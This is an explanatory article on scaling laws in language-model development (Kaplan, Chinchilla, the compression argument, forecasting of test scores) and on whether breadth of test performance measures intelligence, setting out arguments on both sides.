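# Scaling as the default path to AI progress, and breadth as the measure of intelligence

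## What scaling, breadth and depth mean

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data, which takes more computing power. The leading AI companies have built their language models this way since about 2020, and most of the field's money now goes to scaling. These companies also tend to report progress as breadth, meaning higher scores on more kinds of test, from law exams to graduate-level chemistry. Critics raise two independent objections. Some think that part of the money spent on scaling would buy more progress elsewhere. Others think that a long list of passed tests is weak evidence of intelligence.

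### From next-token prediction to a test score

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a common word or part of a rarer one. For every token in its vocabulary, the model calculates the probability that it comes next in a text. After "The kettle began to", it might give 50 per cent to "boil", 25 per cent to "whistle" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". The model makes this calculation with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters. "Model size" means the number of parameters, which is hundreds of billions or more in large models.

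A program sets these numbers automatically. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it goes through a very large body of text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. If that token was "whistle", the program adjusts the parameters very slightly so that the model would give "whistle" a little more than 25 per cent if it saw the same text again. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In a simple design, where every parameter takes part in every prediction, doubling both the parameters and the text takes about four times the compute.

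The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. At 25 per cent for "whistle" the error is about 1.39. At 50 per cent it would be 0.69, and at complete certainty zero. Loss is the average of these errors over a long stretch of text that the model did not see in training. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as

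$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where N is the number of tokens and the term after the logarithm is the probability of each token given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of L. A loss of 1.39 is therefore a perplexity of 4, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, a term that OpenAI uses, is loss under another name.

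A pretrained model only continues text. Given the question "Why do kettles whistle?", it may well produce four more questions about kettles, because the first could have come from a school worksheet. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many later methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

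Researchers test a finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right answers. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. Scores on it rose from about 44 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86 per cent for several models by 2024, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Once models score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers write harder ones. They also combine scores from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number.

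Models with similar pretraining loss can have different test scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain, which pretraining loss alone would not have shown.

### Four claims about scaling and breadth

Arguments about scaling often mix up four claims. The best supported is that larger models trained on more data get better. This claim rests on the finding, described in Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), that training loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute grow, following a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A scaling law is a formula that researchers have fitted to such a curve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) treats the basic idea as obviously true at some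 level and as the foundation of the industry, then explains why scaling is harder in practice. These laws predict loss, the number from the kettle example. Lower loss has also come with better reasoning and mathematics, as Lorica notes, but that is a separate finding that the formulas do not include.

The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that enlarging current kinds of model is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. It drew an early burst of support in 2022, after DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that handled hundreds of tasks. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* disputed the announcement that the hard work was over and only scaling remained, calling this at best a false summit on the right path. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, separate two questions that the announcement treated as one: whether scaling will go on producing gains,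 and whether those gains will ever amount to general intelligence. A person can accept every scaling law and expect further gains, yet deny that they will ever amount to general intelligence. The reverse view is less common but coherent. Someone might doubt steady improvement, expecting long stretches in which a bigger model brings nothing visible and then sudden jumps, but still believe that enough scale will produce general intelligence.

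Another claim is that scaling is the best default, meaning that money and talent should go to it unless there is a specific reason to put them elsewhere. This claim compares scaling with the alternatives, so facts about scaling alone can't settle it. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scaling laws but thinks they offer poor returns. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* summarises his argument as being that the laws are "actually pretty bad", and that progress will stall fairly soon unless models begin to speed up AI research or somebody finds another thing to scale. François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize, objects to the opportunity cost. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", AGI being artificial general intelligence. A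 laboratory director could believe that general intelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet, and still spend next year's budget on a larger model because no other project offers as sure a return. Another director might think that scaling is enough but want the effort to go elsewhere, because a cheaper route may exist or a fast arrival may be dangerous.

The remaining claim, that breadth measures intelligence, is about how to score a system and leaves open how to build one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) come close to this claim in *On the Measure of a Model*. They want to evaluate a model by how widely and reliably it performs across tasks, but would drop the word "intelligence", which they think has no stable definition and fails to predict performance on practical work. Their position does not commit them to larger models. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) hold nearly the opposite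 views in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They agree with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge, but they reject generality as the goal. They argue that more compute will let engineers know less about proteins when they build a system to predict how proteins fold, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

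### Three senses of "general"

People use the word "general" for three different properties. One is breadth, which means doing many tasks now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, uses this sense when it defines general-purpose AI as systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that too coarse and proposed five levels in 2025, the highest being a system that can carry out the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

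The ability to learn many tasks as needed is a separate property, and a system can have it while doing rather little today. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) equates intelligence with this ability. Chollet argues that skill at a task proves little by itself, because a developer with unlimited training data can reach whatever level the test requires. This holds even for a test of many tasks if the developer knows them all beforehand. Chollet instead ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. At the low end, a classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing many like them. Further up, a robot makes a cup of coffee in a strange kitchen, and at the top people take on tasks unlike anything they have met. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that can do tasks from AI that can learn to do them, and would measure the latter by how fast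 it learns. Here, adaptability means how quickly, and with how few resources, a system learns a task it was not trained for. Even careful work can mix the two properties. Morris and colleagues, for example, count learning new skills among the things that a general system does.

The word "general" can also describe only the training data. A model trained on novels, court rulings and computer code has had general training in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes such systems' ability to do many tasks to this variety. That is a causal claim, and a plausible one for language models, but a learning method can be general without varied data or a broad finished model. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, used a single method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The method learned slowly, over millions of games, and each trained network played only one of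 the three and was trained only on its own games.

This makes it hard to classify systems as specialist or general. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as their example of a specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt it to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. The first classification is based on the domain the designers aimed at, and the second on the number of uses that followed.

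Depth is how competent a system is within one domain, including on its hardest and newest problems. Gato was broad and shallow. With one set of weights it played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it was mediocre at much of this. A modern chess engine is narrow and deep. It beats every human player but can do nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. But Carlsen could learn bridge, and the engine could not. A count of the tasks each can perform today would not show the engine's greater depth or Carlsen's greater adaptability.

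A LessWrong essay, *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI*, compares two imaginary systems. System A has 1,000 separate capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has 100, but each extends to domains slightly outside what it was trained on. B may overtake A if it can keep extending, using each new domain as a step to the next, but A's longer list may be worth more if B stalls after one step. The essay raises the concern that scaling produces systems like A, which people mistake for systems like B.

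### The main positions and the questions between them

Sarma and colleagues place Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who expect current designs, with more compute and some help from AI-assisted research, to reach general intelligence soon. (Language models drafted most of their text and RAND staff checked it, so its descriptions of individuals call for some care.) They report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, thinks models that predict text token by token cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is even more sceptical and doubts deep learning as a whole. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economy to absorb the technology slowly, whatever it can do. On measurement, Dhar and colleagues favour breadth, while Chollet favours efficient learning. The philosophers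 Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject any single scale because AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others.

Some of this is disagreement about words or values. Four questions of fact remain.

1. How much recent progress came from scaling pretraining? The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, credited recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. In November OpenAI released loss figures for 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same release as its title suggests. The test text was OpenAI's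 own code, however, and a falling loss does not by itself reveal whether size, data or better methods brought it down.
2. Does performance across many tasks reflect one ability? If a single general factor lies behind most scores, a broad average measures something real. If separate skills merely rise together because developers train for all of them, the average depends on which tests somebody chose to include.
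3. Do general-purpose models outperform specialised ones? Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will lose to a protein specialist, unless it contains something like that specialist inside it.
4. Does broad training produce new ideas and fast learning? For Sarma and colleagues the most informative evidence would come from training runs that cost ten billion dollars or more. They would look at whether the resulting models cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem, with questions of cause and effect, and with long tasks of many steps.

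## The case for scaling as the default path

Defenders of scaling usually start from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found that, in one field after another, building expert knowledge into programs helped for a while, but simpler methods with more computing power then overtook them. Chess programmers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied mainly on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Speech researchers relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract until statistical methods did better. Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed around the amount available today falls behind after a few years, while search and learning improve as more becomes available.

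Sutton's lesson is advice about choosing methods, and it is weaker than people sometimes suggest. As *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of teaching notes, points out, Sutton advocates scaling compute where possible but does not claim that this is always the most efficient path. Sutton has also come to doubt that language models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton granted that they use enormous amounts of computing power but objected that they get their knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton expected them to run short of such text and eventually lose to systems that learn from their own experience. On that view, language models may turn out to be the next example of the old mistake of relying on human knowledge. A defender can answer that a general learning method extracts this knowledge, without anyone encoding it by hand, and that the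 same method works on any text.

The scaling hypothesis is older than the essay. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs: From GPT-3 to o3* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's slogan that with a large dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as size, data and compute grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details, such as a network's depth or width, mattered little by comparison. For size alone, the curve was L = a/N^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* calculates that, with such a small exponent, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about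 16 per cent.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a fuller formula, which takes its name from a model called Chinchilla that they built to test their findings:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "The kettle began to" could continue with "boil" or "whistle", and even a perfect model couldn't always predict which. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as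 N and D grow.

Kaplan's curve has no constant like E. According to *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, the two laws behave similarly within a certain range but very differently beyond it, because under a pure power law the loss falls to zero.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, re-estimated the five constants from Hoffmann's data. They put the irreducible loss E at 1.8172. In the term for model size, A is 482.01 and α is 0.3478, and in the term for training text, B is 2085.43 and β is 0.3658.

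We can use these values to work out why Chinchilla was a better use of compute than Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
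| Irreducible loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.031, but its smaller amount of training text raised it by 0.057. Making Gopher a little bigger would not have closed the gap. With Gopher's 300 billion training tokens, no model, however large, would get below a loss of 1.95, and matching Chinchilla would take about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

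Although the predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differed by only 0.026, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a 57-subject exam.

### Two corrections to the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's exponent was 0.50, which means the model and the text should each grow 3.2 times. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) notes that models before Chinchilla tended to follow Kaplan's balance. Gopher was one of them, with about one token of training text per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

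Researchers have explained the error in several ways. Hoffmann's team pointed out that Kaplan's had trained every model on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule. (The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually shrink it towards zero as a run nears its planned end. A model's loss halfway through a long run is therefore worse than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there.) *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the small models that Kaplan mostly studied. A simulation of the Chinchilla study under the same conditions gave exponents close to Kaplan's. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced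 Kaplan's law on two datasets and traced the error to three other choices: how to count the computation in the network's last layer, how long to warm up the learning rate at the start, and how to tune the training algorithm at different model sizes. Correcting these brought their results into excellent agreement with Chinchilla.

Hoffmann's own fit turned out to be faulty too. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered part of the original data from the published plots and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The error margins were also implausibly narrow, since margins that tight would have needed hundreds of thousands of training runs and Hoffmann had about 400. The constants also implied a different balance of size and data from the 20 tokens per parameter that the same team had used to build Chinchilla. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*,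 attributes the fault to a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them and so stopped searching too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are nearly equal, so under the formula the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, close to the 0.50 that Hoffmann had found by other methods.

According to 新智元, the DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman thinks the first of these mistakes probably led the industry to waste huge amounts of compute on models that were too big and undertrained. The mistake also shows that a scaling law is a curve somebody fitted to experiments, and that the fit can be wrong. But the corrections concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. None of them overturned the finding that more of both lowers the loss, which the case for scaling depends on.

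### Reliable returns or diminishing returns

The exponents also determine how much scaling an improvement requires. To halve the loss that comes from limited size, a developer has to multiply the parameters by 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3. Halving the loss from limited data takes 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7, times the text. Doing both takes about 49 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the resulting model would have 514 billion parameters and be trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and the total loss would fall from 1.974 to 1.896, or 4 per cent. Halving both again would multiply the compute by another 49, to about 2,400 times the original, and reduce the loss by half as much.

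Critics such as Toby Ord consider these returns terrible. Defenders accept the arithmetic and agree that the returns diminish, but they are impressed that the returns keep coming at a known rate. Each 49-fold increase halves the remaining reducible loss, and the formula includes no point at which this stops.

Defenders add that the price of compute is falling. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, regardless of how it is carried out, so the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over the past decade hardware improvements have raised compute per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 each year, while spending has grown by a factor of about 2.5. Together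 these have increased the compute of the largest training runs about fourfold each year. Algorithms have also improved, so that a given result takes about a third of the compute it took a year before. With both trends combined, effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, has grown roughly tenfold a year.

The 49-fold step takes 2.8 years at a fourfold annual increase and 1.7 years at a tenfold one. The industry has therefore been able to buy an improvement that looks ruinously expensive at fixed prices every two or three years. Spending is the hardest part of this growth to sustain. Chips can keep getting cheaper and algorithms can keep improving without anyone paying more, but investment that grows 2.5-fold a year will eventually be limited by the size of the economy.

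The case for scaling also depends on how much a small fall in loss improves practical performance. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish 37 per cent of such tasks. At 99.5 per cent, it will finish 61 per cent. Halving a small error rate can turn a tool that people have to watch into one they can mostly leave alone. Loss is not an error rate per step, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why somebody could accept the formula and still expect large practical gains.

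Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in compute gives slow, steady progress if each equal step in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, and exponential progress if new abilities grow in proportion to compute. They think either is possible, or something in between.

### Why better prediction might mean more ability

The formula describes a model's loss, but people buy language models to do useful work. Defenders of scaling therefore need a reason to think that a better predictor of text is also more capable. They most often argue that prediction is a form of compression.

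A file compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more likely data. The ideal length of a code in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of what it encodes. If a model gives "whistle" a probability of 25 per cent, the word takes 2 bits, and at 50 per cent it takes 1 bit. Adding up these lengths over a whole text gives the size of the compressed file. This sum is the same as the loss, apart from the base of the logarithm, so training a model to predict text is the same task as training it to compress text.

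It is hard to compress text well by memorization alone. A large collection of text contains many arithmetic problems, and storing the answer to each would take a lot of space. A model that could multiply would do better, because it could predict the digits after "37 × 43 =" even if it had never seen that problem. The same goes for grammar, the rules of a programming language and the motives of characters in a novel. Proponents of scaling hope that training a model to predict text forces it to acquire whatever abilities produced that text.

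The compression argument supports Pachocki's view that later methods mostly harness what a pretrained predictor has learned. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a job. If this is right, improving the predictor benefits every product built on it. Pachocki trusts loss enough as a measure to propose that rival companies compare their models by it and base shared safety standards on it.

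Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the compression argument most directly, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how well 31 publicly available models from many organisations compressed web pages, Python code from GitHub and mathematics papers, using the newest text they could get so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, so loss per token can't be compared between them. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. This held across models of different sizes, designs and training data.

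That is strong evidence that loss is a good indicator of a model's average score, but weaker evidence that lowering the loss causes the score to rise, since a laboratory that trains a better predictor probably does other things better too. The study by Huang and colleagues was also limited to short questions and to models that had not yet gone through post-training, and it left out poorly trained models because their results were too noisy. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects to treating code as one more kind of natural language, because code follows strict rules and expresses its abstractions in formally defined parts such as functions and classes.

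Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning models are trained after pretraining to work through a problem at length before answering. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. These two factors explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference. Among models with the same loss, later ones scored higher by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a whole improved by about 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was about half as fast (52 per cent, with a margin from 35 to 75).

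Both sides can use this. Loss matters a good deal, as one would expect from the compression argument. Yet roughly half of the pace remains when loss doesn't change, which is a lot to attribute to "harnessing". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects to Pachocki's proposal on the same grounds, saying that loss covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". Loss can also make a capable model look poor. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was, because it gives some of the right answers a probability of zero.

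### Forecasting test scores from loss

Even if loss tracks the average score, a company planning a new model wants to know which specific capabilities it will have, and these are much harder to forecast. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to OpenAI's release, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scores are hard to predict partly because of how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. Suppose that a small model, out of everything it might write next, gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and each wrong answer less than that, so it gets the mark. A larger model gives the right answer 6 per cent but a tempting wrong answer 7 per cent,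 so it loses the mark despite the improvement. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied how closely results on individual questions follow the amount of compute, across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options on offer, the share fell to 40 per cent. Converting that comparison into a right or wrong score weakened the correlation further.

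Since then forecasts have improved, at least for whole benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that starts at 6 per cent accuracy goes to 25, then 50, 71 and 84. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, even though the underlying law is regular. Somebody watching only the score might mistake the fast rise for a sudden breakthrough and the levelling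 off for a limit to progress.

They fitted the constants on smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting loss and converting it to accuracy, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps.

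An error of two points is impressive, but a 6.7-fold increase in compute is a short extrapolation when halving the reducible loss takes a 49-fold increase. Krajewski and colleagues also had to leave out runs that scored within five points of chance, which were too noisy to fit. The method therefore cannot forecast abilities that small models do not yet show at all, which are often the ones people most want to know about. OpenAI extrapolated further for GPT-4, forecasting its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues recount that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

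### The practical argument

A research director can prefer scaling without settling any of this. The practical argument has three parts, all about how scaling compares with other ways to spend the same money.

One method serves many domains. A company that designs a system for contract law has to start again for chemistry, but a pretrained model has read about both, and the cost of training it is spread over everybody who uses it. Huang and colleagues found the same relation between compression and scores in knowledge, coding and mathematics, which is what one would expect if a single kind of training improves all three. (Whether the result beats a specialist at the specialist's own job is a separate question.)

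Laboratories can also forecast the returns from scaling. They can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a way to take some of the risk out of extremely expensive training runs. An untried idea may be worth far more than a larger model, but there is no such curve for estimating its value, so a director will find it harder to justify spending several billion dollars on it.

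The same formula helps in planning for a model's use after training. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a model which will serve many users should usually be smaller than it would be under the Chinchilla balance, and trained on more text to make up for it. Under their constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but each answer would take roughly half the compute, so the smaller model is clearly the better choice for a product with millions of users.

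Lastly, scaling requires little knowledge of the domain. To improve a model's chemistry, its developers can add chemistry papers to the training text without knowing what a covalent bond is. Sutton's lesson has the most practical force here, because experts are scarce and slow to train. What they build for one problem seldom carries over to another, whereas computing power can be used for any of them. Scaling still takes skill. Raschka mentions the work of deciding how much code to include in the training mixture, and a wrong choice can waste a lot of money, as the Kaplan error shows. But these skills concern training in general, so a company that acquires them can use them again in its next model, whatever that model is for.

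### What proponents concede

Few defenders think all of this can continue unchanged. One worry is a shortage of text. Two rounds of halving from Chinchilla would take about 62 trillion tokens, and the formula assumes fresh text of the same quality throughout. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage fairly smoothly, with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This would change what scaling means, since a model would learn less from what people have written and more from its own attempts, which is closer to what Sutton recommends.

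*Scaling Laws* goes further and says the easiest gains, which came from just training bigger models on web text, are already exhausted. It says progress now comes from better data, post-training and letting models compute for longer when they answer. OpenAI's recent loss figures make the claim of exhaustion harder to defend for pretraining as a whole, although Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute instead of time.

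Proponents also accept that a fitted curve is reliable only near the data it was fitted to. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws "highly predictive" over a limited range and cite cases where simple scaling laws failed. They consider it possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Their report, from one of the companies that have invested most in scaling, lists scaling as one of four routes from human-level AI to more capable AI. The others are new paradigms, large collectives of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself.

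## The case against scaling as the default path

Most critics of scaling accept that larger models trained on more text get better, but object to treating scaling as the default, which means researchers have to justify a different idea but not a bigger model. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue this at length in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They grant that scale is useful in some cases, but think the field gives it too much attention and other research too little credit.

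Criticism of scaling predates ChatGPT. *Green AI* (2019) surveyed papers from three leading conferences and found that 75 to 90 per cent, depending on the conference, aimed to improve accuracy. Far fewer aimed to improve efficiency, and the paper proposed that the field reward both. It conceded that putting more resources into a model still improved it, though with diminishing returns.

### How much size explains

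Varoquaux and colleagues dispute the assumptions that size drives improvement and that every interesting problem needs a large model. To challenge the first, they plot performance against memory use or running time for six kinds of task, including outlining structures in medical scans, finding objects in photographs and making predictions from tables. Performance tends to level off as models grow. They also cite a public ranking of language models in which scores vary as much within a size class as between classes. Differences in design explain some of this variation. On business tables, for example, methods built from decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster, because their structure suits data in columns.

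So size alone does not explain how good a model is. The paper's abstract goes further and claims to refute the assumption that "performance improvements are driven by increased scale", but these results don't refute it. Any score capped at 100 per cent must eventually level off. Memory use also doesn't measure training text, so a small model trained on ten times as much as its rivals counts as small, even though its developers scaled up the training text.

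The evidence against the second assumption is better. Varoquaux and colleagues report that Eriksson's team, predicting seizures in epilepsy patients, found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop. Rajkomar's team published deep-learning results on hospital records in 2018, but logistic regression did equally well in their own appendices. A robot that can serve dishes and do other household tasks uses a 22-megabyte vision network with 11 million parameters.

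All of these tasks have a narrow, fixed output. Logistic regression is not suited to drafting a contract or repairing a large program, and companies mostly buy large models for open-ended work of that kind. The examples support a rule for choosing a model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule as national policy: first define what the task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, then pick the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin. The paper treats Varoquaux's findings as grounds neither for making scaling the default nor for always opposing it.

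### Costs, priorities and power

Training gets most of the attention, but Varoquaux and colleagues estimate from figures for ChatGPT's daily users that answering queries overtakes training in energy consumption within a few weeks of a commercial launch. General-purpose models also use more energy per answer than models built for a specific task. Varoquaux and colleagues do not expect efficiency to solve the problem, because greater efficiency leads to greater use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Their best example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current era of AI. It used a few graphics chips to do the work of tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and the field responded by buying more graphics chips. To address this problem, Ravindran and colleagues propose a cap on total resource use.

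Critics of scaling also argue that incentives distort research priorities. Reviewers ask for experiments at large scale, and prizes, jobs and grants go to whoever tops a benchmark. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a loop in which benchmarks, money and inflated claims keep research narrowly focused. Problems that researchers can study well on small models, such as how a system should report its own uncertainty or how to tell cause from correlation, earn less credit. Highly cited papers give some idea of what the field counts as progress. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 such papers from two leading conferences and found that only 15 per cent explained how the work connected to a need in society.

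Another objection is that scaling concentrates power in a few large companies. Varoquaux and colleagues report that three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and that young start-ups pass up to 80 or 90 per cent of their early funding back to cloud providers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that the advantage accumulates because computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next round of hardware. University groups may be free to study whatever they like and still be unable to check a claim about a leading model, because they can't afford to reproduce it.

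Critics of scaling often cite diminishing returns to compute. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that such returns would limit the power of the largest developers, because each further multiple of spending would buy a smaller lead. In their model, even a company that scales exponentially faster than everyone else ends up with little advantage in capability, and developers on small budgets catch up.

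Critics tend to argue both that scaling improves models very little and that it gives a few companies lasting dominance. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if dominance comes from something other than model quality. Cloud companies already have the customers, contracts and data centres, and a slightly better model may win most of a market. In that case, neither weaker returns to scale nor a switch to smaller models would disperse power by itself. Gundlach and colleagues also assume a fixed body of text to predict. Competitors might not catch a company that used its lead to gather new kinds of data or speed up its own research.

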